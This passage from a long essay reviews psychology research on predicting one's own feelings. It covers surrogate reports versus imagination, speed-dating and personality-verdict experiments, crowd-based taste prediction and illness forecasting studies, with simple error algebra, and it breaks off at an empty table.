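Adults still mispredict how disappointments and victories will feel, even after living through many of them. This is partly because they seldom put a number on what they expect, so they have nothing definite to check. They also avoid what they dread, so they never find out that it was bearable. When they do notice an error, they can blame it on the event (the roller coaster was lower than it looked) without changing their view of how well they cope. Quick, explicit feedback helps. Gilbert and colleagues cite experiments in which people with claustrophobia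 predicted their fear of an enclosed space and then entered it, and their predictions became more accurate within a few trials.

Outside the laboratory, people rely on memory, which tends to supply unusual examples. In *The least likely of times*, Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005) asked some people to recall any instance of an event and others to recall an atypical one. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only those free to choose any instance made extreme forecasts. The others knew that their example was unusual and allowed for it. According to the British Psychological Society's digest of the study, the researchers give the example of a patient who dreads the dentist because of one bad visit, and suggest deliberately recalling such a visit as an extreme case.

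A report avoids this error only if nobody selected the experience for being memorable. A surrogate who rates his dental appointment as he leaves is probably describing an ordinary one. But if the patient asks her friends what the dentist is like, they will search their memories as she did, and she may hear about their worst visits.

People also misremember what they predicted. Before the 2005 Super Bowl, Meyvis and colleagues asked Philadelphia Eagles fans to predict their general happiness five days after a loss. The 19 who cared about the game predicted 3.95 on average on a 7-point scale. The Eagles lost, and five days later these fans rated their happiness at 4.89 but recalled having predicted 4.47. Their predictions were off by 0.94 points, but they remembered them as off by only 0.42.

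The same thing happened among 73 supporters of John McCain in 2008. They forecast 1.89 on a 9-point scale, felt 2.73 and recalled forecasting 2.44. These questions were about the election result itself, so the forecasting error also counts against the view that people predict such specific feelings accurately.

Misremembering a forecast seems to slow learning. In another of the studies, 40 students predicted how much an important purchase would affect their happiness, and by the end of the semester it had made no detectable difference. Students who remembered their forecasts fairly well lowered their general belief that purchases affect happiness by 0.71 points on a 7-point scale. Those who remembered them badly lowered it by 0.27, which was not significant. In a final experiment with jelly beans, Meyvis and colleagues showed some participants their old forecasts, and these participants adjusted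 their next forecasts more than the others did.

People can also miss a forecasting error because they misremember the experience rather than the forecast. Meyvis and colleagues mention holidaymakers who enjoyed a bicycle trip less than they had expected, but later remembered enjoying it as much as expected. A forecaster who uses a surrogate's report doesn't have to rely on her own memory, but if the surrogate reports long after the event, he has to rely on his memory.

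People can misjudge an experience they have only just had, so forgetting can't explain all of these errors. O'Brien (2019), in *Enjoy It Again*, ran seven studies with 3,356 people on what it is like to repeat something. In the first three, everyone went through a museum exhibit, a film or a video game once in full. Some participants then predicted how they would react to doing it again, and others did it again. The predictors expected repetition to be duller than it was. According to The Citizen's *You're more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds*, those who repeated the activity enjoyed it as much as they had the first time.

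Misconstrual can't easily explain this, since the predictors had just finished the same film or game. O'Brien argues that doing something once gives people an exaggerated sense of having seen all of it. When they imagine a repeat, they replay the same experience in their minds, as Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy* puts it, but a real second viewing includes details they missed.

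People expect to tire of a film faster than they do. This is the opposite of the neglect of adaptation, which leads them to expect a slower recovery from misfortune than they have. Telling everyone to expect more adaptation would therefore make forecasts about films worse. A report from someone who has watched the film twice avoids the error without any such rule. In this case the predictors could also have used themselves as surrogates, since their enjoyment of the first viewing would have been a better forecast of the second than what they imagined.

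### When a report should beat imagination

A surrogate report can avoid all of these errors if it comes from the right situation, at the right time and in answer to the right question, but it cannot remove the differences between the person reporting and the person predicting. Gilbert thinks these differences are usually small. In National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, he points out that nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and winning to losing, and that friends and neighbours are even more alike. But those examples concern whether something feels good or bad, which people already predict well, while surrogation requires people to agree on how good or bad it feels.

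A little algebra shows how much agreement it takes. Let *b* be the average error of imagined forecasts, *τ* the standard deviation of those forecasts, *σ* the standard deviation of what people actually feel, and *ρ* the correlation between forecast and feeling. Let *k* be the correlation between the surrogate's feeling and the forecaster's, which is zero for a random stranger. If surrogates report accurately and are on average as happy as the forecasters will be, the average squared errors are

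imagination: *b*² + *τ*² + *σ*² − 2*ρτσ*

surrogation: 2*σ*²(1 − *k*).

In the romance study by Gilbert and colleagues, *b* was −1.53, *τ* 1.56 and *σ* 1.16 for breakups. The study doesn't allow *ρ* to be calculated, so the estimate here uses Mathieu and Gosling's average of .28. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 2.3 points for imagination and 1.6 for a random stranger's report. Imagination would be more accurate only if *ρ* were above about .95.

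For new relationships, where *b* was only −0.12, the result reverses and imagination is more accurate. With *τ* at 1.19 and *σ* at 1.12, the typical error is about 1.4 points for imagination and 1.6 for the stranger's report. Surrogation should therefore help most where imagination produces large errors and people react alike, as Gilbert and three colleagues argued in 2009. Even for a new romance, a better-chosen surrogate's report could be more accurate than imagination if *k* were above about .23.

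## Did one person's report beat imagination in the experiments?

One person's report beat imagination in three experiments by Gilbert, Wilson and their co-workers. Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Wilson published two of them in *Science* in March 2009, in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson had run the third by 2006. In each experiment, some people forecast their feelings from information about an event, others forecast from one surrogate's report, and everyone then went through the event. The researchers could therefore check each forecast against what that person felt, which is not possible in the illness studies.

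### A five-minute date

The dating experiment involved 33 women and eight men, all undergraduates. From the accounts in Time (2009) and National Geographic, it went roughly like this:

1. A woman had a five-minute speed date with one of the men and rated how much she enjoyed it, from 1 to 100.
2. A later woman, who was about to meet the same man, received either that rating or the man's photograph and a short profile.
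3. She predicted how much she would enjoy her own date.
4. She then saw the information she had missed, so every woman went into the date knowing both the profile and the rating.
5. After the date, she rated her enjoyment on the same scale.

The rating was a single number, while the profile gave the man's name, age, height and home town, and his favourite film, sport, book, song, food and college class.

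Women who forecast from the rating had an average error 49% smaller than women who forecast from the profile, according to a sentence of the paper that Time quotes. The Harvard Crimson's *Psych Study Investigates Predictors of Happiness* reports the paper's explanation that people imagine the features an event is sure to have and leave out those it is only likely to have. For example, a woman who reads a profile knows how tall her date will be, but she may not picture the two of them laughing together, which is quite likely and matters more.

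News reports give the sample as 33 women, but the abstract, which Bownds reproduces, gives it as 25. The abstract probably leaves out the first woman to date each of the eight men. These eight women had no earlier rating to read, so they could serve only as surrogates. The published percentages support this reading. After the dates, 84% of the women said a profile would help them more than a rating in predicting a future date. That is exactly 21 out of 25, and no whole number of women out of 33 rounds to 84%.

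### An unflattering verdict

In the other 2009 experiment, 88 students each wrote a story. They believed that a fellow student would read it and classify them as personality type A (positive), B (neutral) or C (plainly negative). Type C people were said to "sacrifice their beliefs because they seek contentment rather than challenge" and to have partners who tended to leave them for someone more suitable.

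Half of the students read full descriptions of all three types and predicted how they would feel about being classified as each one. Before making their predictions, students in the other half each saw only how one student from a separate group of 25 had felt on being classified as type C. They read the descriptions afterward. Everyone was then told they were type C, whatever they had written.

This time the surrogate's report reduced the average error by 63%. The result is in one way more impressive than the dating result, because the students who relied on imagination had already read the verdict they were going to receive and still misjudged how it would feel.

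Lambert (2010) wrote in *Pleasure by Proxy*, a *Harvard Magazine* article, that asking someone who has just been on a cruise makes people "30 to 60 percent more likely" to predict their own enjoyment accurately. But the 2009 paper measured how far the average forecast missed, and a reduction in that distance doesn't translate into a probability of being right. The experiments also didn't involve cruises.

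### A prize and a dull task

Walsh and Ayton describe a less well-known study by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson in which one group received a prize, then did a tedious task, and reported how they felt. A second group knew they would also get the prize and do the task. Half of them learned what the prize was, while the other half learned only how one member of the first group had felt.

The people who had the report predicted their feelings well, while those who knew the prize predicted theirs badly. Walsh and Ayton suggest that the people who knew the prize imagined getting it but not how the task would affect them. If so, they expected to feel better than they actually did.

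The researchers came close to tricking people here, since they gave them details of the pleasant part of the event and let them neglect the dull part. But ordinary descriptions often do the same. A hotel brochure shows the beach but not the queue at the airport. A traveller's rating of the whole trip takes the queue into account, even if he never mentions it, because he stood in it.

### Most people would rather have had the profile

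After their date, 75% of the women in the dating experiment said that the profile would have let them forecast it more accurately than the rating. For a future date with a different man, the figure was the 84% already mentioned. In the personality experiment, the researchers described the procedure to 63 other students, who by a wide margin also expected the descriptions to be more useful than another person's reaction.

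Gilbert and his co-authors stress that the participants held this belief "even after it had failed them". By the end, each woman had seen both the profile and the earlier woman's rating, and knew how much she herself had enjoyed the date, so a profile reader could have noticed that the rating came closer than her own guess.

One date is weak evidence, though. Suppose that errors from both methods follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that the profile's errors are typically twice as large. The profile would still give the closer forecast about three times in ten, and a woman for whom it did would reasonably have drawn the wrong conclusion. This can't explain all of the 75%, but it makes the failure to learn less surprising.

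Lambert also says that both groups of women preferred to have the profile and photograph for their next date. That preference is easier to defend than the belief about accuracy, because a woman about to talk to a stranger for five minutes may want to know his favourite film so she has something to ask him.

The women given only a rating had nothing else to go on. "In our study, we forced them to use it," Gilbert told The Harvard Crimson. Walsh and Ayton object that this rarely happens in life, since someone who reads a film review usually also knows who stars in the film. The 2009 experiments show how well people forecast when a report is all they have, but not how they combine a report with a description, which Walsh and Ayton designed their illness studies to examine.

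### How precise are the percentages?

The 25 forecasters were divided between two conditions, so only about 12 or 13 women forecast from ratings. These women also shared surrogates, because there were just eight men. If the first woman to date a man gave an unusually generous rating, it could have affected the forecasts of two or three later women.

The 95% confidence interval for the 49% reduction, which came from groups of 12 and 13 women, runs from roughly 8% to 72%. For the 63% reduction, which came from two groups of 44 students, it runs from roughly 49% to 73%. Both intervals assume that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, which makes the standard deviation of an absolute error about three quarters of its average.

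These intervals don't account for the shared surrogates, so the true ones are probably somewhat wider. The evidence that a report "halves" the error is therefore weak for dates, although the evidence that it reduces the error is stronger. The personality experiment gives much better evidence of a large improvement.

### Was it this man, or speed dating?

The profile was a poor basis for predicting a conversation. A list of favourites doesn't show whether a man listens or is nervous, and how five minutes with him go depends largely on such things. A fairer comparison might have given the women a video of him talking. The dating experiment compares a rating with only one description, and a richer description could have done better.

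National Geographic reports Gilbert's answer to a related worry, that the men may have lied in their profiles. If the men had made themselves sound better than they were, the women would have expected too much, but the women had a better time than they had predicted. This is a good reply to the charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't address how little the profiles contained, since even an honest list of a stranger's favourite foods can easily make him seem duller than he is.

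Because the women underestimated their enjoyment, the rating did not correct the impact bias, which would have led them to expect too much from a pleasant event. Their error looks more like the earlier finding that people underestimate how much they will enjoy talking to strangers. The 2009 paper opens with examples of people overestimating their reactions to good and bad events, so a reader could easily assume that the daters made the same mistake.

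The direction of the error may not matter much for the general argument. The prize winners apparently overestimated how good they would feel, and the daters how bad, and a report improved the forecasts in both cases.

But the underestimate makes it harder to tell why the ratings helped. An earlier dater's rating of 75 is evidence both that this man is good company and that speed dates at this college are more fun than people expect. If most of the improvement came from the general information about speed dates, the rating of a date with a different man would have worked nearly as well, and so would the average rating of all the dates. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it had no group of women who received another man's rating. The difference matters to anyone choosing between two men, because general information about speed dates would raise her forecast for both without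 helping her choose.

Using another person's report is more complicated when two people help to create the event. In his interview with Time, Gilbert considered whether a man's former wife could predict how a new wife would find being married to him. He first said that she couldn't, because the man behaves differently with his second wife. Then he laughed and said that he was probably falling for the biases he studies. His first answer has some merit, because the same man can be a different companion to two women. Such differences have less time to show in a five-minute conversation than in a marriage.

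### Did the rating change the date?

Every woman had seen the earlier woman's rating before she met the man, so both groups had the same information during the date and neither could enjoy it more because it knew more. But the rating could still have influenced how much the women enjoyed the date, or what number they gave it afterwards. A reader of Bownds's post similarly objected that people may adjust their reactions to match others' to avoid seeming boastful or self-pitying.

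Such an influence would favour surrogation even if it affected both groups equally. Let *r* be the earlier rating and *e*₀ the rating a woman would have given if she had never seen it. Suppose that seeing *r* moves her a fraction *w* of the way towards it. Her reported enjoyment is then

*e* = *e*₀ + *w*(*r* − *e*₀),

and if she had used *r* as her forecast, her error is

*r* − *e* = (1 − *w*)(*r* − *e*₀).

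If a woman forecasts 80 because the earlier woman's rating was 80, but would have given 60 on her own, a *w* of 0.25 moves her rating to 65 and reduces her error from 20 points to 15. The same influence does not systematically bring a profile reader's enjoyment closer to her forecast, because she made that forecast without seeing the rating.

For this to explain the whole 49% reduction, *w* would have to be about one half, assuming that it left the profile readers' average error unchanged. That seems like a lot of influence for one number to have over how a woman rates a live conversation. But some of the influence could be on how she uses the 1 to 100 scale rather than on how she feels. The numbers on the scale have no obvious meaning, so a woman who has seen someone else rate a pleasant date 80 may use 80 for a pleasant date too. A moderate *w* is plausible, and could account for some of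 the measured benefit.

The personality experiment is open to the same objection. A student who has read that someone else took the verdict calmly may take it more calmly himself. He may also be embarrassed to report that it upset him.

The 1998 comparison with rejected job applicants avoids this problem because none of them saw anyone else's rating. Other applicants' reactions still predicted an applicant's feelings better than imagination did, but the comparison used a group's average, which is steadier than one person's report.

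### Seeing what another person saw

The experiments in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (Zhou, Majka and Epley, 2017) also test whether people react alike, but without letting a report influence anyone's feelings. Participants predicted someone else's feelings instead of their own.

In the first experiment, 12 people looked at 50 pictures, ranging from very negative to positive, and rated how each made them feel while a webcam recorded their faces. Another 73 people then tried to predict these ratings after seeing the pictures, the recordings, or both. PsyPost's *To understand others' minds, 'being' them beats reading them* (2017) reports that people who saw the pictures were much more accurate than those who saw only the faces, and that seeing the faces as well did not improve accuracy. Chicago Booth Review's *Understanding Other People Requires 'Being' Them, Not Reading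 Them* (2017) reports that in one of the experiments, the picture group was more accurate 92 percent of the time.

Predictors still did better by seeing the picture than by seeing the face when the people on camera tried to make their faces as readable as possible. Yet when predictors could choose between the picture and the face before each trial, they chose the picture only about 48% of the time. In the last experiment, people tried to work out how they had felt about pictures a month earlier. They expected to do better by watching their own recorded faces, but did better by looking at the pictures again.

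Two differences between the experiments could explain why the event was a better guide than another person's reaction here, but not in the 2009 paper. First, the reaction here was a facial expression, which is a much poorer record of a feeling than a stated rating because people can feel a good deal without showing it. Second, the predictors who saw the pictures had the experience themselves instead of reading a description of it, so they could use their own reactions, which a woman waiting to meet her date cannot do.

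Zhou and colleagues never gave the predictors a stated rating, because the predictors had to guess that rating. The experiments therefore can't show whether a rating is better or worse than going through an event oneself.

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Zhou and colleagues call looking at the pictures "simulation", because the predictor is in the same situation as the other person. They also call it "surrogation" in the introduction to their paper, which is excerpted in Bownds (2017), *Underestimating the value of being in another person's shoes*. In the forecasting experiments, neither word refers to going through the event oneself.

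The picture experiments do support the assumption behind surrogation, that people in the same situation feel much the same. If a predictor's reaction to a picture is a good guide to a stranger's, the stranger's reaction should also be a good guide to the predictor's. Zhou and colleagues also found that people underestimate this similarity, which would help explain why the daters wanted the profile.

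It is less clear how far this agreement extends to speed dates, because the pictures varied so much. Two people can disagree about the details of most of them and still agree that the worst are horrible. Lambert quotes Gilbert predicting that if two random people ranked every possible human experience, their lists would have "99 percent overlap", but this is a guess about an even wider range, from a weekend in Paris to a blow on the head.

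The correlation between two people's ratings depends partly on how much the events they rate differ. Suppose each person's rating of an event is a shared component plus a personal one, and the personal component has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the shared component has a standard deviation of 30 points across events, the two people's ratings will correlate at 900/(900 + 100), or .90. If that standard deviation is only 10 points, the correlation drops to 100/(100 + 100), or .50, although the two people are as alike as before. Eight men from the same college are probably closer to the second case.

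### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

A search, though not exhaustive, found no independent repetitions of the dating and personality experiments. In a project report on Grantome covering work from 2010 to 2014, the research group says it replicated its results with a Korean sample. It also says that people expected friends' reports to be more useful than strangers', but that the two were equally useful.

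The Korean work appears to be *Just Because You Like It Doesn't Mean I Will Too* (2015), by Lee, Wilson and colleagues, including Gilbert. Korean and European American participants predicted how much they would like unusual combinations of food. The main finding was that the two groups gave similar weight to another person's rating. This is good evidence that the reluctance to rely on others is not peculiar to Americans, but it is not a second demonstration that relying on them makes forecasts more accurate.

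Outside the group, Burkman (2012) wrote a thesis at the University of North Texas on immune neglect and surrogation, and He and Bond (2013) studied how consumers use other buyers' ratings and comments to predict their own enjoyment. He and Bond noted that almost nobody had directly compared the effects of ratings and comments on consumers, which leaves open whether a bare number is the best form for a report.

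A new dating experiment could address the main doubts with two small changes. The researchers could give some women the rating of a date with a different man, to separate information about the man they would meet from information about speed dates in general. They could also withhold the earlier ratings from another group and check afterwards how well those ratings would have predicted the women's enjoyment. If the ratings still did better than the women's own forecasts from the profile, influence from the earlier dater could not be the reason.

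## Whose report is the best guide?

In the dating experiment, each woman got her rating from whoever happened to meet the man earlier. Outside the laboratory, people can usually choose whom to ask. Someone wondering about a film can ask a friend, look up the average of a thousand strangers' ratings, or follow the one reviewer who always seems to agree with her. The best choice depends on how closely each source matches her own reactions, and on how well she can judge that match.

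### How alike do two people have to be?

The earlier comparison of imagination with surrogation concerned a single event, for which a random stranger's *k* was zero. If two people instead rate a long series of events, such as films, their ratings can rise and fall together because neither enjoys the bad ones, so even strangers can have a positive *k*.

If both people's ratings have the same mean and the same variance *σ*², and correlate at *k*, copying the surrogate's rating gives the same average squared error as before:

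2*σ*²(1 − *k*).

When the forecaster relies on imagination, let *b* again be her average bias and *v* the variance of her errors from film to film. Her average squared error is then *b*² + *v*.

In an invented example on a 0 to 100 scale, *σ* is 20, *k* is 0.5, *b* is 15 and *v* is 324. Copying the report gives an average squared error of 400, or a typical error of 20 points. Imagination gives 225 + 324 = 549, or about 23 points. The report is slightly more accurate, but it would be less accurate than imagination if *k* fell below about 0.31. If her imagination had no bias, its typical error would be 18 points, and the report would be more accurate only if *k* were above about 0.6.

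A forecast copied from the surrogate's report is also too extreme. If he gives a film 90 when the average film gets 60, he probably liked it partly for reasons of his own. The forecaster does better to multiply his rating's distance from the average by *k*. With *k* at 0.5, she should forecast 75. This lowers the average squared error to *σ*²(1 − *k*²), which is 300 in the example, or a typical error of 17 points.

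The table gives the typical error of each method at different values of *k*. Imagination misses by 23.4 points in every row.

| *k* | One report, copied | One report, moved towards the average | Average of ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.3 | 23.7 | 19.1 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.4 |

The adjusted report beats imagination even when *k* is zero, because the forecaster then ignores the surrogate and predicts the average for every film. To make the adjustment, she needs to know that average and have some idea of *k*, and she can't learn either from a single report.

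Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022), in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, use a formula that separates the sources of a copied report's error. In the example, 100 of the total error of 400 comes from the report being too extreme, and moving the report towards the average removes that part. The other 300 comes from real disagreement about which films are good, and rescaling can't remove it. The formula also accounts for generous raters. If the surrogate scored everything 10 points higher than the forecaster would, the error would rise from 400 to 500, but she could subtract the 10 points once she noticed the pattern.

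For some questions *k* is close to zero. Lambert's article in Harvard Magazine gives the example of people's favourite numbers, where a stranger's answer is no help. The article calls such cases rare, but one person's report can be a poor guide even when people disagree less completely.

### Friends, strangers and advice

Most people would expect a friend's report to be more useful than a stranger's. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, tested this and two other common beliefs about how to predict one's liking for something new:

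- "I know better than others": a description of the thing is more useful than another person's reaction to it.
- "Birds of a feather": a friend's reaction is more useful than a stranger's.
- "My friends know me": a friend's advice, meaning how much the friend thinks we will like the thing, is more useful than how much someone else liked it.

They found that people hold all three beliefs and rely on them too much. Sometimes a stranger's reaction led to better predictions than a description did, sometimes a stranger was as good a guide as a friend, and sometimes advice was no better than a reaction. The "sometimes" makes the published claim weaker than the one in the group's report to the National Science Foundation, that friends and strangers were equally useful.

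A friend's advantage may often be too small to notice. In the invented example, if a stranger's ratings correlated with the forecaster's at 0.4 and a friend's at 0.5, asking the friend instead of the stranger would reduce her typical error from 21.9 points to 20. The forecaster would probably never notice that difference, and an experiment would need many participants to detect it.

A further weakness of advice is that the friend has to guess someone else's feelings. Fujisaki and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such guesses were often inaccurate, even between people who had known each other for a long time, while the adviser's own liking was a fairly good predictor. In *Do You Know Me?*, Johar and Gershoff (2006) found that people overestimate how well their friends, especially close friends, know their tastes, for example in films.

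In two experiments reported in *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads* (Tunney and Ziegler, 2015), people who knew each other better judged each other's preferences more accurately for lifestyle items, but not for health items. So it is usually safer to ask a friend "Did you like it?" than "Will I like it?", especially about an illness.

Fujisaki and colleagues tested a way to get more predictive information from one person. They asked 543 Japanese adults how much they would like to hang various paintings on their wall, and how much they thought the average person would. In a second study, 56 students answered similar questions about 24 pieces of music. The researchers then calculated how well each person's answers would have predicted how much everyone else liked the paintings or music.

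Averaging a person's own liking with their guess about the average person's liking predicted other people's liking better than the person's own liking did. For music, the typical error fell from roughly 29 points to 26 on a 0 to 100 scale. Most of the improvement came from less extreme forecasts, since the guess pulls a strong personal opinion towards the middle. The combined answer predicted about as well as the average of 1.9 people's own ratings for music, and of 1.4 people's for paintings. Averaging helped most when the person had unusual tastes, even though such people were worse at guessing what others like.

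Nobody in these studies read anyone else's rating before giving their own, so the accuracy can't come from one rating influencing another, as it could have in the dating experiment.

### When a crowd helps

Averaging many people's reports also makes the forecast less extreme, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If *n* people resemble one another as much as they resemble the forecaster, the average squared error of their mean rating is

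*σ*²(1 − *k*)(1 + 1/*n*).

When *n* is 1, this is the formula for a single copied report. Ten reports give 90% of the reduction that an unlimited number would, for any value of *k*.

Real crowds are less uniform. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2018) built a model in which the gain from asking a crowd depends on how similar its members' tastes are to the forecaster's, how diverse the members are, and how clearly the forecaster's own judgements separate what she likes from what she doesn't (her taste discrimination). Someone may know exactly which pop songs she likes but have only vague feelings about ambient music, and might rate the same ambient piece 40 one day and 60 the next.

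Diversity helps because quirks that everyone shares don't cancel out. Suppose that ten people's ratings each correlate with the forecaster's at 0.5 but with one another's at 0.8, as might happen in a close family. In the invented example, their average would have a typical error of 18.1 points, compared with 14.8 if the correlation among them were only 0.5. Averaging the family's ten ratings would be slightly worse than taking one person's report and moving it towards the average.

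IESE's *Taste Test* (2018) describes two laboratory studies in which Müller-Trede and colleagues tested their model. In the first, 108 people heard pieces of music in many styles and rated how much they liked each one and how familiar it was. In the second, people watched clips from short films and forecast how much they would enjoy the whole films. A week later they watched the films and rated them. In both studies, a simple average of other participants' judgements predicted a person's liking well. The film study is closer to the experiments on surrogation because its participants made a forecast and then had the experience.

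The best crowd to consult depends on how well the forecaster knows the subject. According to IESE, almost any outside opinions help someone who knows little, while someone who knows the subject well does better with opinions from people who share her tastes. A crowd of about 10 to 15 people can be enough if it combines similarity with diversity.

People seem to choose advisers in roughly this way. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2011, *Receiving advice on matters of taste*) ran four studies of musical choices and found that people with high taste discrimination preferred a similar adviser's opinion to the majority's, and that people with low discrimination did so less. The difference makes sense if a person with vague tastes can't easily tell who is similar to her, because her past ratings are a poor record of what she likes.

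Taste discrimination is hard to measure, though. Müller-Trede and colleagues used familiarity with the music as their indicator. In the music study by Fujisaki and colleagues, familiarity made no detectable difference to how well one person's liking predicted another's. Surprisingly, ratings that people found harder to give better predicted other people's liking. These ratings may have been less extreme.

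### Copying the person most like you

If similarity helps, the obvious strategy is to find the most similar person available and copy their ratings. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) call this the doppelgänger strategy in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*.

They illustrate it with an invented woman, Sofia, who is choosing between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*. She and her friend Bob have given identical ratings to the three other superhero films they have both seen, and Bob slightly preferred *Fantastic Four*. Her five friends' average rating is higher for *Batman*, 3.2 to 2.6. If Bob's taste really matches hers, she should follow him, but three films are very little evidence that it does.

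To find out which strategy works best, Analytis and colleagues used a website's records of people rating 100 jokes from −10 to +10. Unusually for such data, 14,000 of the people had rated every joke. The simulation went as follows:

1. Divide the people at random into communities of 250.
2. Pick between 5 and 75 jokes as the ones that everyone in a community has already heard, and use them to calculate how strongly each pair of members' ratings correlate.
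3. Set aside 25 other jokes, which form 300 possible pairs.
4. For each person, use other members' ratings to predict which joke in each pair that person rated higher.
5. Repeat the procedure 2,000 times.

Copying a randomly chosen person gave the right answer for about 54% of pairs, barely better than a coin toss. With few shared jokes, more than four fifths of people did best by averaging everyone's ratings, or everyone's except those of people whose tastes seemed opposed to theirs. After about 15 shared jokes, giving more weight to people who seemed similar became better on average. At about that point, averaging only the ten people who seemed most similar (a "clique") also became better than averaging the whole crowd. With 75 shared jokes, the strategies that mostly ignored similarity were best for only 10% of people.

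The doppelgänger strategy was almost never the best for anyone, however many jokes people had shared. With five shared jokes, a close match could be luck. Even if nobody in a community had tastes related to Sofia's, one or two of the other 249 members would probably match her ratings with a correlation above 0.95, and copying one of them would not help her predict which other jokes she would like.

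By a rough calculation, comparing more shared jokes makes Sofia's best match only a slightly better guide. A person's ratings correlated with other people's at 0.11 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If someone rated jokes at random, their correlations with other people would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the standard deviation of real similarity is probably about 0.10. A correlation calculated from 25 jokes is typically off by about 0.20. The best match among 249 people will therefore seem to correlate with Sofia at about 0.75, but the true correlation will average only about 0.24. With 75 shared jokes, it rises to about 0.30. The crowd's average rating correlates with a typical person's at 0.33, and Sofia can use it without searching for a match.

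This also explains why a clique works better than a double. Some of its ten members are there by luck, but their quirks tend to cancel out. Analytis and colleagues found that the best clique size was about 100 people when there were few shared jokes and about 30 when there were many.

Only people with unusual tastes gain from looking for similar others. The crowd's average picked the right joke more than 70% of the time for people with the most mainstream tastes, but it did worse than chance for people whose tastes ran against the majority's. With enough shared jokes, people in this second group did better by copying the person who seemed most like them than by following the crowd, but using a clique or a weighted average was almost always better still.

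Finding the right people to ask is also more worthwhile if Sofia agrees strongly with some people and hardly at all with others. If she agrees with everyone about equally, it hardly matters whom she asks. Analytis and colleagues point out that people tend to befriend others like themselves, so Sofia's friends may differ little in how similar they are to her. Working out which of them are most similar would take even more shared experience than it did with the jokes.

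Jokes may be an extreme case, since people agree about them so little. The simulation also measured only how accurately one could predict which of two jokes a person would prefer, not how funny the person would find them. But similarity is hard to estimate from a short record, whatever is being rated. A trial copy would avoid this problem because the original would know the two were alike from having made the copy, without having to compare their past ratings.

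### Learning from people who want something different

A report can be useful even when the person giving it has preferences somewhat different from the listener's, as long as the listener allows for the difference. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, tested whether people make this allowance. Participants played in groups of four as scientists collecting salt from alien oceans. Each had a grid of squares and 14 clicks per round, and could see where the others had clicked and how much salt they had found. Each scientist wanted a different salt, so the best square differed between players. But the rewards on the four grids correlated at about 0.6, so a good area for one player was usually good for the others.

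In the first experiment, 128 people made sensible use of one another's finds. When another player found a rich square, participants tended to search near it, though they stayed closer to their own good finds. They also became more likely to copy the exact square, but the increase was about twice as large for trying a neighbouring one. In the model that best described their behaviour, other people's results count as the same kind of evidence as one's own, but noisier. Allowing for that noise is much like moving a report towards the average before using it.

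Participants could have gained more from other players' results. In computer simulations, the model did best when it treated those results as somewhat noisier than a player's own. The participants it described best acted as if the results were far noisier than that, and those who relied more on others scored higher. When Witt and colleagues lowered the correlation between grids to about 0.1, a model that ignored other players described behaviour best, so people seem to notice when others' experience is irrelevant to them. In this task, though, the rewards were points that everyone could see exactly, whereas a person's report of a feeling can also be wrong.

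In a dissertation on consumer reviews, *Accidentally Bayesian*, Shen (2016) showed participants how often a reviewer had agreed with them about other products. Participants then read the reviewer's opinion of a new product and estimated how likely they were to like it. Shen compared their estimates with those given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Participants underestimated how often the reviewer had agreed with them, especially about products that both disliked. They also gave the review too much weight, especially if it was negative. These errors pushed the estimates in opposite directions, so the results were often close to the Bayesian answer. That makes the estimates reasonable given the evidence, but it doesn't show that they matched what people later felt.

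Participants gave too much weight to other people's opinions in Shen's experiments and too little to other people's results in the experiments by Witt and colleagues. One possible reason is that the players in Witt's experiments could find things out for themselves with the next click, while Shen's participants read a review and had little else to go on.

Shen illustrates the Bayesian rule with Lily, who likes 80% of the Chinese restaurants she tries. A coworker whose verdicts have matched hers 70% of the time recommends a new one. Assuming the coworker agrees with her equally often about places she likes and places she dislikes, Lily should be 90% confident she will like it. If they had agreed only 55% of the time, she should be 83% confident.

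The 90% depends on the coworker being harder to please than Lily, because the assumption implies that the coworker likes only 62% of restaurants. If the coworker also likes 80%, the two would agree 68% of the time even with unrelated tastes, because they both like most places. Agreement of 70% would then be hardly any evidence of shared taste, and the recommendation should raise Lily's confidence only from 80% to 81%.

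## What do people do when they have both a description and a report?

People outside the laboratory rarely have to predict their feelings from a report alone, as some of the daters did. A patient who hears how happy other patients are also knows the name of her illness, and a digital mind that receives a trial copy's report would also know what the edit does. How useful a report is therefore depends partly on how much weight people give it when they can also imagine the event. Walsh and Ayton measured that weight in five questionnaire studies, mostly with university students.

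### Kidney disease and an invented illness

In all five studies, respondents imagined a diagnosis and predicted their happiness a year later. In the first study, about kidney disease, one group saw only an average rating of 6.5 out of 9 from ten people with an unnamed condition. A second group read a description of kidney failure and dialysis, which would require hours on a machine every week, for life or until a transplant. A third group got both. Walsh and Ayton excluded people who had the disease or were close to someone who did, which left 591 respondents.

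Respondents who saw only the description gave an average forecast of 3.83. Those who also saw the patients' average of 6.5 gave 4.36, closing only a fifth of the gap. Those who saw the patients' average without the description came closest to it, at 5.69, but they may also have pictured something milder than kidney failure.

Respondents rated their current happiness at 6.8, so they may not have believed that people on dialysis were almost as happy as they were. In the second study, with 254 people, Walsh and Ayton therefore replaced the real average with an invented, much lower one of 2.5. This time the description made no reliable difference to the forecasts of people who had the report. It was less likely to change them, because the description and the report now led to similar forecasts.

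People may also bring their own ideas about kidney disease. For the third study, with 489 participants, Walsh and Ayton made up a virus called piciloma that causes occasional headaches and shivers. They told respondents that ten patients had an average happiness of 3, 5 or 7.

| Illness | Reported average | Forecast from report only | Forecast from report and description | Forecast from description only |
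|---|---|---|---|---|
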